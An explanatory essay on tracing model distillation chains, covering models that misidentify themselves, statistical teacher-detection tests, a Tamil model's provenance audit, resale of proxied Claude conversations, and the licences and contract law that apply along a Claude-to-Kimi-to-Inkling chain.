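Some models give another company's name when asked who they are, and people often take this as proof of distillation. The best-known case is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which reportedly called itself Claude about 15 percent of the time in July 2026. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) repeats the figure without showing a measurement. In the same post, ignacyr finds no evidence that Inkling was distilled, although Thinking Machines had already disclosed using data from Kimi K2.5.

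The 15 percent figure appears to come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes his study, in which GPT and Qwen models never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. Most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one wording of the question, so any single percentage depends heavily on which wordings the researcher chose and how often he used each.

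*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* also reports that K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs without any instructions on July 17, but in none of 40 runs across four settings on July 20. The first 10 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent. If the rate on July 20 had been 15 percent in each setting, the chance of seeing no such claims in 40 runs would have been about 0.15 percent. The post suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Outsiders could not go back and test the earlier version because Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights.

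There are several innocent explanations for a wrong name:

- The public web contains a great deal of text written by Claude and about Claude, and a model can learn from it without its developer ever querying Claude.
- A model may guess its identity from the conversation. *Who do LLMs self identify as* suggests that Chinese text from a language model is more likely to come from DeepSeek, which may explain why Claude sometimes claims to be DeepSeek.
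- Developers often train their models not to call themselves ChatGPT, which may leave Claude as the next most familiar name. In Greenblatt's study, K3's reasoning mentioned OpenAI as the creator to avoid three times as often as Anthropic.

Models commonly misidentify themselves. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, more than a third named a different model at least once. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, which covers 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages, 8.2 percent of the answers named another company.

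| Model | Named its own maker (%) | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4 | OpenAI (77.1%) |
| Meituan's LongCat 2.5 Preview | 9.8 | Anthropic (41.2%) |
| Tencent's Hy3 Preview | 32.2 | Anthropic (29.2%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.3 | Anthropic (3.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.5 | DeepSeek (2.6%) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 100.0 | none |

A model's wrong answer about its own name doesn't prove that it was distilled from the model it names. In the table, Claude Opus 4.8 named itself correctly every time in English but only 67.3 percent of the time in simplified Chinese, where it sometimes called itself DeepSeek. This fits the idea that it guesses from the language. Kimi K3.1 Pro's perfect score doesn't prove that it wasn't distilled from Claude, because a developer can replace the name "Claude" in the training data or teach the model its proper name afterwards.

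More specific evidence deserves more weight. Greenblatt found that K3 could reproduce the dated version names that Anthropic uses for Claude in its programming interface, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". But Claude does not use these names for itself, and K3 could have learned them from public code, where programmers write them to connect to Claude.

The style of K3's answers is evidence against simple imitation. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88 percent of its answers, compared with 11 percent for K3. K3's use of dashes matched GPT-5.2's, while Sonnet used none. The researchers chose these features by hand, so this evidence is also limited. Kimi K2.5 has also introduced itself as Claude, in response to "hi", but the same innocent explanations could apply.

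### Testing past the intermediary

A test can identify the first teacher in a chain if the second step passes on the student's weights. Jang and colleagues tested twelve public models that other developers had made by further training two Qwen models, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1 through text. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates for all twelve models on each of four sets of questions. It picked something other than R1 for both original Qwen models, which had not learned from R1. Ten of the twelve models had kept R1's style through reinforcement learning or similar training without new R1 answers.

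DistillDetect was less reliable on these chains. On mathematics, it also found R1 every time when it compared each model with the original Qwen. When Jang and colleagues gave it the distilled version instead, it found R1 for only three of the twelve, because the comparison then showed only what the last developer had changed. An auditor who mistakes the intermediary for the original base model will miss the first teacher in the same way.

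Closed teachers can leave lasting traces too. The open model OLMo 2 was trained partly on answers from GPT-4o, and even after reinforcement learning its style was closer to GPT-4o's than it had been before distillation. Dream-7B learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Jang and colleagues found traces of both in four models that other developers built from it. The researchers knew the teachers in advance and measured whether the style had moved towards them, which is easier than picking an unknown teacher from a list.

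Training on a new teacher's text can quickly hide the old teacher. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them again on 800 answers from another. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 29 of 36 cases after 80 answers, and in all 36 after 200. In a similar experiment with 1,000 answers, they removed the new teacher from the candidates to test whether SCOUT would identify the old one. It did so in 15 of 18 cases after 50 answers, but in only 6 of 18 by the end, the rate expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

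The maker of an intermediary model often does something similar. Moonshot's Kimi Team reports fine-tuning K2.5 on answers from its own earlier and specialised models. If K2.5 had learned from Claude before that, the fine-tuning could have masked Claude's style with Kimi's. A developer who then trained another model on Kimi's answers would pass on mostly the style Kimi had after fine-tuning.

A two-hop chain through text, in which a new student learns only from the intermediary's answers, is harder to test than a chain that ends with fine-tuned weights. The experiments by Jang and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about it, because their two-teacher students kept the same weights throughout. The papers by Shi, Liu and Xu and their respective colleagues all define the problem as a single hop from teacher to student. Nobody therefore has a reliable detection rate for a chain such as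 Claude to Kimi to Inkling.

The choice of candidates is a particular problem in such a chain. Jang and colleagues tested seven students of R1 against ten candidates, and SCOUT picked R1 all seven times. When they added each student's six siblings, which had also learned from R1, SCOUT picked R1 only once. The students still had R1's style, but the siblings shared it and matched them more closely. DistillDetect, which had access to each student's earlier version, still picked R1 six times out of seven.

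The opposite mistake happens if the auditor leaves out the true teacher. Suppose Kimi did learn Claude's style and a start-up then trained a model only on Kimi's answers. An auditor who includes Claude but not Kimi may find a strong match with Claude and accuse the start-up of using Claude directly. SCOUT can report no match, but this is only partial protection. It made no false matches when Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher, but none of the other candidates in that experiment had learned from the missing one. In a real chain, the closed model and the missing intermediary may have very similar styles.

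More questions can't always solve this. Jang and colleagues prove that if two training histories are equally likely beforehand, no test of the model's outputs can tell them apart with an accuracy above

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the outputs would differ between the two histories, from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation. If TV is 0.1, the best possible test is right 55 percent of the time. A model that learned from Claude and a model that learned from a close imitation of Claude might differ that little. An auditor would then need the developer's records or an earlier version of the model.

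A watermark avoids the problem of missing candidates, but it weakens with each hop. In the formula from Xu and colleagues, the p-value depends on n(g − γ)². If a student's preference for green tokens is 2 percentage points above normal and a second student keeps a tenth of that excess, the owner needs 100 times as many pieces of text for the same p-value, or a million instead of 10,000 in the example above. The true loss at a second hop is unknown and might be much smaller.

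### How many innocent models a test flags

Even a good test produces many false positives if an auditor applies it to enough models. Suppose an auditor screens 500 models for traces of one closed teacher, using a test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If none learned from that teacher, the test will still flag about five. If ten learned from it and the test finds 90 percent of those, the auditor gets nine correct matches and about five false ones, so roughly a third of the matches are false. If only one learned from it, about five out of every six matches are false.

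Testing against several candidates adds more chances for error. Li and colleagues found one false match in 2,400 comparisons. At that rate, comparing 500 models with 16 possible ancestors, which takes 8,000 comparisons, would produce about three false matches. SCOUT made no mistakes in 19 trials, but that is too few to establish its false-positive rate as precisely, and the rate could still be 15 percent. If it were, a screen of 500 models that should all pass would flag about 75.

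The auditor can demand stronger evidence when testing more models. To keep the chance of any false match among 500 innocent models below 1 percent, each test needs a p of no more than 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002. With a watermark, reaching this threshold takes only about 2.3 times as many pieces of text as reaching 0.01. The threshold is harder to apply when comparing styles, because the auditor cannot calculate the false-positive rate from a formula and would have to measure it by testing thousands of models with known histories.

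The chance that a matching model is guilty also depends on other evidence about it. In the example with ten guilty models out of 500, each model has a 2 percent chance of guilt before the test and a 65 percent chance after a match. If access records or an admission had already raised the chance to 50 percent, a match would raise it to 99 percent. Jang and colleagues advise against treating a match as conclusive without independent evidence of where the model came from.

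## How the record of sources is lost

A developer's records could settle many cases that statistical tests can't, but only if someone noted each source when it was used. A finished model's weights do not link back to its training data, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues explain in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where language models' data comes from. They also warn that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources. Even a developer with complete records of the student's training data may not know what the teacher was trained on.

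### The Agaram audit

In October 2026 three developers released Agaram 2.5B, a Tamil language model with 2.5 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes their rule for generated data, which allowed closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini to plan the work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations, but not to write the replies that Agaram would learn to imitate. Open-weight models, mainly Google's Gemma 4 31B, wrote those replies.

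The team then traced the fine-tuning data of a version it had opened to the public for four days that month, and found text from closed models in two places. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written the user's side of 1,056 conversations, which the rule allowed. The team had also broken the rule by using Claude to rewrite 37 lines, including some of the answers, while updating 122 fixed question-and-answer pairs about the model's identity. Each pair appeared eight times in training, so up to 296 of the 976 resulting examples contained Claude's wording. The released version did not train on these pairs.

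The lines Claude wrote can't have passed on much ability, since the pairs covered little more than the model's name, its makers and how they trained it. The mistake probably happened because nobody regarded correcting an old file as generating training data.

Far more closed-model text came from public datasets. Agaram's last stage of pretraining included 51,699 examples from a Tamil translation of Alpaca, whose English answers came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and 93,932 from Tamil Orca, which includes text generated by GPT-4 and Gemini. Together they made up about 15 percent of the documents in that stage's instruction data. If they were of average length, they accounted for about 230 million of Agaram's 50 billion training tokens, or roughly 0.5 percent. Unlike the identity pairs, these examples were used to train the released model.

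The team's ban on closed models' replies applied only to text it generated itself, so the ban did not cover these datasets. The team accepted any downloaded dataset that was published on Hugging Face under an open licence, however the publisher had produced it. Earlier in the project, it had reviewed the origins of each dataset, but it replaced those reviews with this simpler rule. Someone who heard only that open-weight models wrote Agaram's replies would wrongly conclude that no closed model had contributed to it. Three years after Stanford published the Alpaca data, new models were still being trained on answers from OpenAI's models, in this case in another language.

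The audit is credible partly because the team reports its own mistake. Outsiders can't repeat the audit, since the team has not released the training data. Nor can they trace the sources past Gemma, because Google has not published Gemma's training data.

### Licences that change between copies

The team's rule for downloads relied on licence labels, and at least one label did not match the original licence. Stanford published the Alpaca data under CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use, and asked people to use models trained on it only for research. The Hugging Face card for the Tamil translation lists GPL-3.0, a software licence that allows commercial use. Agaram has an Apache 2.0 licence, which also allows it. A developer who traced Agaram's sources would see both of these labels before reaching the one that forbids commercial use.

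Kumaresan and colleagues published a notice with Agaram that names the training material whose terms differ from the model's licence, so a careful user can find the conflict. If a developer fine-tunes Agaram and copies only the licence label to the new model's page, everyone who uses or builds on the new model would lose that information.

Such mismatches are common. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It reported that popular hosting sites had licence omission rates above 70 percent and error rates above 50 percent. In 2025 James Jewitt and colleagues followed licences from Hugging Face into software projects on GitHub. They found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in more than a third of the steps from a model to an application.

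Wrong licence labels are harder to catch than missing ones, because a missing licence leads people to ask about it. Even a correct label is only a partial record of sources. Tamil Orca's card, for example, lists Apache 2.0, but a developer couldn't learn from that label alone that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote some of the text.

### When a tool comes between the models

Closed models can also contribute indirectly. Interconnects gives the example of a new model trained on text from olmOCR, a PDF converter that had learned from GPT. The record can omit GPT even if nobody conceals anything, because the last developer may list the documents as its source and olmOCR as software, and never ask how olmOCR was trained.

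Agaram has a similar link in its own history. The team turned scanned Tamil books into text with an open model called indic-ocr and a commercial AI service from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Their output accounts for about 175 million training tokens, or a third of one percent of the total. The words belong to the books' authors, but the licence for indic-ocr treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative, and Sarvam's terms restrict training on its output without written permission. The team asked both providers for permission and had not received it by October 26. The record therefore has to include both tools, even though Agaram learned little from them beyond what the books contained.

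"Trained on its outputs" is a useful description as long as the student imitates content that the teacher composed. One way to check is to imagine that the developer had used a different, equally competent model at the first step, and to ask how much of the final training text would have changed:

- If the model wrote answers, most of the text would be different.
- If another system then translated those answers, as with Tamil Alpaca, the wording is no longer the teacher's but the content still is.
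- If the model trained a tool that transcribes documents, nearly all the text would stay the same. The exceptions are errors, and these can be hard to spot. The Agaram team found that such tools sometimes replace one real Tamil word with another, which its filters could not detect.
- If the model only graded or filtered text that others had written, it affected which examples the student saw but composed none of them.

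By this test, the description stops being useful at the transcription tool. "Trained on text transcribed by a tool that learned from GPT" is longer but doesn't suggest that GPT's reasoning passed to the final model. Grading also needs a precise description. Moonshot's Kimi K3 graded most of the replies that the Agaram team used to compare versions of its model, so it influenced which version the team released. An accurate record would list Kimi K3 as a grader, since calling Agaram its student would be misleading and leaving it out would hide its influence.

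Hohensinner and colleagues note that researchers increasingly propose using language models to label and filter training data, because there is too much of it for people to check. More of the record of sources will then consist of models that labeled or filtered the data but did not write it.

### Saved conversations for sale

Some developers may buy a closed model's answers without a reliable record of where they came from. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so many people there use proxy services, which forward their requests through accounts elsewhere. Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that some charge as little as a tenth of the official price. The operator's server handles every request and response and can save them. Records of coding sessions are especially valuable for training because they contain real engineering problems, many attempts to solve them, and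 solutions that a person has checked.

Anthropic alleges that operators save such conversations without their customers' knowledge and sell them. It says the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that people used to reach Claude. It also alleges that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was meant to collect those models' answers.

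The evidence for a large trade is mixed. Several Chinese developers say that proxy operators make their real profit from the saved conversations. Qian writes that systematic resale "remains unverified", but later in the same article she describes the data as demonstrably entering other markets. Her most concrete example is a set of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning datasets on Hugging Face with no clear source, which could have come from someone's ordinary use of Claude. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) describes the sale of logs without Qian's caveat, but he relies on her account and adds no separate evidence. Anthropic's allegation against SenseTime is more specific, though it rests on Anthropic's own investigation.

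The label on a saved conversation can also be wrong. A proxy operator can charge for an expensive model but send the request to a cheaper one, and the customer sees only the answer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of such services, found widespread substitution. In one result quoted by Qian, a service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00 percent on a medical test, while Google's official service scored 83.82 percent.

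A dataset sold as Claude's answers may therefore contain answers from Qwen or GLM, and a developer who trained on it could honestly but wrongly report Claude as a teacher. An admission used as evidence for a hop is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of which model it was using. The developer knows which files it trained on, but if it bought them or collected them through a proxy, it must rely on the seller's claim about which model produced them.

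### Customers who may have received Claude's answers

Anthropic's September report also alleges that two makers of open-weight models substituted Claude for their own models. It says Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Claude Opus. It says DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used its models through certain coding programs. According to Anthropic, both companies saved exchanges and used them for training.

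Anthropic makes a different allegation against Xiaomi, that it replayed its customers' sessions through Claude to make training data. Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to those customers. As far as Anthropic could tell, then, someone who collected answers from Xiaomi's service would have received answers from Xiaomi's own model.

By September 22, China's internet regulator had summoned all seven companies in the report and was investigating two of them, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Neither had commented publicly by then, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which broke the story, cites people with knowledge of the matter. The regulator was concerned that Chinese users' data may have reached an American company, but its investigation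 was still open on that date. If it confirmed this, there would be evidence from outside Anthropic to support the claim that the two companies forwarded requests, but not that they trained on the replies.

If the allegation is true, a developer who collected training data from Moonshot's or DeepSeek's online service could have collected Claude's text without knowing it. The resulting model would have learned directly from Claude, while its developer named Kimi or DeepSeek as the teacher in good faith. A developer who downloaded the published weights and ran them could not have received Claude's text this way, because the weights have no connection to Anthropic's service. The downloaded model would generate its own answers, though it might have learned from Claude during its own training.

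Even a low rate of forwarding would affect a large collection. Suppose a service forwards a share f of its requests at random, and a developer collects n answers. The chance that at least one came from the other model is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.1 percent and n is 10,000, the chance that at least one answer is affected is above 99.99 percent, although only about 10 would be. If f is 10 percent, about 1,000 would be. The real share is unknown. Anthropic's count for Moonshot works out to about 30,000 requests a day, but the share can't be calculated without the total number of requests Kimi received. If Anthropic is right about DeepSeek, the forwarding was also not random, so one developer might have received Claude's answers often because of the program it used, and another might have received none.

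Renting an open-weight model from a separate hosting company falls between the two cases. The host has no obvious reason to pay for answers from Claude while charging customers for Kimi, but the customer still can't see which model answered.

The risk for Inkling depends on how and when Thinking Machines obtained its answers from Kimi K2.5. Anthropic's count for Moonshot covers May to July 2026, and Inkling came out on July 15. Thinking Machines used the Kimi answers early in post-training, so it may well have collected them before May. The dates don't matter if it ran the Kimi weights itself.

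### What a usable record would contain

*Real Money, Fake Models* advises researchers who use a proxy service to record its full address, the model version it claimed to offer, the date and the price tier. A developer who trains a model on another model's outputs needs to record somewhat more. The table compares a usable record with *Training Data Documentation*, Thinking Machines Lab's public statement about its data.

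| What to record | What it would settle | Thinking Machines Lab's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's exact version | Which chain the student belongs to | Names no teacher |
| Who ran the teacher: the developer, the teacher's maker or a reseller | Whether another model could have answered | Describes synthetic data as internally generated |
| Dates of collection | Whether a suspected source was available at the time | Collection began in 2025 and continues |
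| The teacher's task, such as writing, translating, transcribing or grading | How much of the content is the teacher's | No information |
| Number of examples and stage of training | How much ability could have passed | "Trillions of tokens" for all data together |
| Licence and terms on the day of collection | Which conditions the developer accepted | Some content may have legal protection |
| The same details for the teacher | Whether there were earlier hops | No information |

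A developer who starts from another model's weights needs a shorter record, which lists the exact starting files, their licence and the training that followed. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can identify the files because it changes if anyone alters them. The Agaram team lists checksums for the compressed versions of its model, so a later developer can prove which copy they used.

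The statement from Thinking Machines describes the company's general practices and does not cover Inkling separately. The phrase "internally generated" is consistent with the company running Kimi's weights on its own machines, but is too general to prove it. The launch announcement names Kimi K2.5, but a reader who saw only the statement would learn only that the company uses synthetic data.

Some developers disclose even less until someone questions them under oath. In the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI. According to Interconnects, Musk first replied that AI companies generally distill one another, then answered "Partly". His answer establishes that some distillation took place but leaves almost all the rows in the table blank.

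The headings in the Thinking Machines statement closely follow California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include protected works or personal information, and when the developer collected the data. Developers must also state whether they used synthetic data, but the law does not expressly require them to name the model that generated it. A company could therefore answer the question about synthetic data truthfully without identifying the teacher model.

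The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks providers to name any general-purpose models on the market that generated their synthetic training data. For Inkling, a complete list would include Kimi K2.5 and the other open-weight teachers that the announcement does not name.

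The template still covers only models that generated data for the provider. It would not reveal the closed model behind a transcription tool, or Claude's answers in a batch the provider believed came from Kimi. To look for Claude outputs in K2.5's own training data, a reader would need a similar summary from Moonshot and would have to trust Moonshot to fill it in completely.

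## Reading the contracts and licences along the chain

Once we know which models a developer learned from, we need to find out what each party agreed to. The closed model's owner sets terms for its customers, the intermediary model's maker publishes a licence with the weights, and the downstream developer chooses a licence for its own model. These documents apply to different people, so a strict term at the start of the chain may have no effect at the end.

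### The closed provider's terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their services to train competing models. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers to use the service "to develop models that compete with the Services".

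The bans don't cover all training. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers let them fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service and train models that sort or classify data, provided they did not distribute the models they trained to do this. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so anyone judging a step in the chain needs the version that applied when the developer collected the outputs.

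In its help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, Anthropic gives examples of what customers may train, such as tools that summarise, search or categorise text, and what they may not, such as general chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The article also forbids using outputs as "training targets", which is hard to reconcile with allowing summarisers, because a developer who trains one on Claude's summaries is using them as training targets. The commercial terms do not name the article as part of the contract, so whether a use is allowed probably depends on the test in the terms, which is whether the new model competes with Anthropic's. Buying Claude through another company does not avoid the ban on training competing models, since Anthropic (2024) put the same restriction in its terms for customers of Google's cloud.

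OpenAI and Anthropic both make the customer the owner of the outputs. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, infers that a customer can publish outputs under a licence such as Apache 2.0, and that OpenAI's restriction on training rival models does not bind people who later receive the text. That fits the wording of the terms, but a customer who trains a rival model on its outputs still breaks the contract, even though it owns them. Anthropic also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a rival, so a customer who publishes Claude's answers for that purpose may be in breach too.

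Anthropic transfers its rights in Claude's outputs, "if any", to the customer, subject to the customer's compliance with the terms. A customer who breaks the terms may therefore never receive those rights. The words "if any" leave open whether Anthropic has any rights to transfer.

The terms also affect how much a provider can recover. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a distiller paid Anthropic $2 million in that period and its model then took $50 million of business from Claude, the cap would be $2 million. California law, which governs the terms for customers outside Europe, generally does not let a contract limit liability for fraud, so the false accounts that Anthropic alleges might lift the cap. Anthropic can also seek a court order to stop the conduct. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is harsher on customers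 because its exclusion of lost profits does not apply to a customer who breaks the use restrictions, and its cap does not apply to wilful misconduct.

### Whom the terms bind

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, a rule called privity. A laboratory that opened accounts with Anthropic agreed to the terms even if its staff used false names, though Anthropic would have to prove who controlled the accounts. A company that takes over the laboratory's contract also takes over its duties, because both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms bind successors.

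A developer who only downloads the laboratory's published model has no agreement with Anthropic, and stricter wording in Anthropic's terms would not create one.

OpenAI's business agreement is broad, but its definition of an end user limits its reach. The customer promises not to train competing models on outputs and not to let its end users do so. An end user is anyone who works under the customer's account or uses an application that connects to OpenAI's API. If a start-up builds a chatbot on GPT and knowingly lets a user collect the answers to train a rival model, the start-up has broken its promise. But published weights do not connect to OpenAI's service, so people who download them are not end users.

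The case is harder if a laboratory secretly forwards its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek have done. Anthropic's terms count a customer's own customers as users and require their use to comply with the terms. But people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi never saw those terms, so Anthropic's contract claim would still be against Moonshot.

Some downstream developers have an agreement with a closed model's owner for reasons unrelated to the chain. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models for its product. Even so, the standard terms do not clearly cover second-hand distillation. Anthropic forbids customers from accessing Claude to train a rival model, but a developer can train on Kimi's answers without accessing Claude. OpenAI's business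 agreement restricts the use of "Output", which it defines as the service's response to input from the customer and its end users. That definition excludes responses generated for others.

A large customer may have negotiated different terms. A provider could also change its standard terms so that customers promise not to train on any model distilled from the provider's own. That promise would bind customers, but they would need a way to know which models it covers.

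### Claims against people who never agreed

Tort law, which deals with wrongs other than breach of contract, can sometimes make someone liable even if they are not a party to the contract. In California, a company can sue someone who induced another party to break a contract with it. The state's Supreme Court set out the requirements in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Bear Stearns* (1990). The company has to show that it had a valid contract, that the defendant knew of it and intentionally acted to cause a breach, and that the resulting breach caused damage.

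The claim of inducing a breach fails against most downstream developers because any breach happened before they were involved. Any collection of Claude's answers for Kimi K2.5 was over by the time Moonshot published the model, so someone who downloaded the weights afterwards cannot have caused it. Thinking Machines released Inkling almost five months after Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot, so it may have known of the accusation when it trained on Kimi's answers. But the accusation does not prove a breach, and a developer does not induce a past breach by learning about it later.

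Knowledge matters more when the outsider's own conduct leads to new breaches. If a developer orders fresh Claude transcripts from a data vendor, knowing that the vendor's sources must break Anthropic's terms to supply them, each order could induce another breach. A developer who pays for an intermediary's next model on the understanding that its maker will distill Claude again takes a similar risk. Planning to use the next version of Kimi is a much weaker basis for a claim, because Moonshot would presumably train it anyway.

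In a claim for unjust enrichment, the closed model's owner would argue that the downstream developer received a benefit at the owner's expense and cannot fairly keep it. The owner wouldn't have to show that the developer caused a breach. The developer's knowledge can matter here too, because a California appeal court noted in *First Nationwide Savings v. Perry* (1992) that the law may distinguish innocent recipients from people who knowingly acquired a benefit.

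This argument is hard to make after two hops. The downstream developer got its benefit from the intermediary's maker, which offered the same thing to everyone, and it has usually spent its own money relying on that offer. The owner would also have to put a value on what came from its model, which no outsider can do for a chain such as Claude to Kimi to Inkling. If the claim is really about copying, copyright law may displace it.

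A provider can also require its customers to impose terms on others. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* require customers to ensure that neither they nor their end users disclose a preview product's output to third parties. Google exempts listed models, including Gemini 3 Flash. If everyone obeyed such a term, no output from the covered products would reach a public dataset.

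A ban on distillation could work similarly, with each recipient of the outputs accepting the ban and promising to require it of the next. To enforce it against the last recipient, the provider would need a right to sue under that recipient's contract. The arrangement fails as soon as one party leaves the ban out of its contract, and a laboratory that hides its distillation from Anthropic will not attach Anthropic's terms to its own model.

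### What the intermediary's licence allows

The intermediary's licence is the document in the chain that a downstream developer is most likely to have read. The table compares how six licences deal with training on a model's outputs. "Student" here means a model trained on those outputs.

| Licence | Example | Training on outputs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Not mentioned, but DeepSeek separately permits it | Keep the notices with copies of the software |
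| Apache 2.0 | Inkling | Not mentioned | Include the licence, keep the notices, mark changed files |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2.5 | Not mentioned | As for MIT, and very large products must display the model's name |
| Llama licence, from version 3.1 | Meta's Llama models | Allowed | The name of a distributed student must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma terms | Google's earlier Gemma models | Allowed, but some students count as derivatives | Distributed derivatives must carry Google's use restrictions |
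| Indic Open Model License | IndicOCR | Allowed, but some students count as derivatives | Distributed derivatives must carry the same licence |

MIT and Apache 2.0 were written long before language models, and their conditions concern copies and modified versions of software. A student model trained only on text that R1 generated contains none of R1's parameters, so the duty to keep notices does not obviously apply to it. DeepSeek removed most of the doubt by stating that people may train on R1's outputs. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 has no such statement, but none of its conditions mention outputs.

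Until July 2024, Meta's Llama licence forbade people to use a Llama model's outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. Since version 3.1, the licence has allowed this, but if the improved model is distributed, its name must begin with "Llama". DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was built from Llama weights, has the word in its name but not at the beginning.

The terms for Google's earlier Gemma models define derivatives more broadly, to include any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. The outputs themselves are not derivatives, so one person can publish a collection of them and another can train on it without ever seeing Google's terms.

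*IndicOCR* (2026), the tool by Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat that the Agaram team used to transcribe Tamil books, has a share-alike licence. According to its plain-language summary, users may distill the model, but anyone who gives a derived version to others, or runs it as a service for them, must keep exactly the same licence. Users must accept the licence before downloading the files, so the licensor can prove agreement more easily than if the files were available without that step.

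Kumaresan and colleagues nonetheless released Agaram under Apache 2.0. The transcription model's licence treats a student as a derivative if the model's output is a substantial part of the student's training data. By volume, the transcribed text was hardly a substantial part of Agaram's. But scanned books may have supplied a larger share of the literary Tamil, which the team describes as scarce, so they had reason to ask for permission.

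Open-weight models can still come with a ban on competition. Krutrim, an Indian AI company, forbids using its model to develop or support products that compete with its core offerings, and extends the ban to derivative works and products based on the model. A developer who downloads such a model accepts much the same restriction as a customer of a closed service.

How enforceable all these conditions are depends partly on whether copyright protects model weights, which is still uncertain. If it does, copying the weights requires permission, which someone who ignores the licence's conditions doesn't have. If it doesn't, the conditions work only as a contract, and the licensor has to show that the user agreed to them. Conditions on student models depend more on agreement, because a student can be trained on generated text without copying any weights.

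### Permission the licensor could not give

Suppose Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, and then published the model under a licence that allows almost everything. Moonshot can license only the rights it holds, so the effect on K2.5's users depends on whether Anthropic's claim is for breach of contract or for infringement of a property right.

If the dispute concerns only a broken promise, Moonshot had the rights it needed to license the model. An author who promises a publisher not to write a second book and then writes one may owe the publisher damages, but people who buy the book have done nothing wrong. In the same way, Moonshot would owe Anthropic compensation, but the licences it gave others would remain valid.

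If Anthropic has a property right in Claude's outputs that extends to a model trained on them, Moonshot could not waive that right. Everyone who copied K2.5 would then need Anthropic's permission as well as Moonshot's. Good faith would not generally excuse copyright infringement, though it might reduce damages.

The licence leaves this risk with the user. The earlier Kimi K2 licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License*, provides the software "as is" and disclaims any warranty of non-infringement. Every project under the ordinary MIT licence uses the same words, so they are not an admission, but they make it difficult for a user to recover losses from Moonshot if someone else has rights in the model. Apache 2.0 disclaims the same warranty, so Inkling's users are in a similar position.

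Anthropic promises to defend paying Claude customers against claims that authorised outputs infringe someone's intellectual property. The promise has exceptions, including for uses that the customer knows or should know are infringing. A downstream developer who wants comparable protection for an open-weight model has to negotiate it with a host or another supplier.

### Composer 2

On March 19, 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, the predecessor of the Composer 2.5 model described earlier. In the announcement, Cursor presented it as its own model and attributed much of the improvement to its first "continued pretraining" run, without naming the base model. Users soon found exposed references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined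 the model.

The omission raised a question about Kimi K2.5's licence. A forum thread, *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, reproduces the one condition Moonshot added to the MIT text. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative work of it must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

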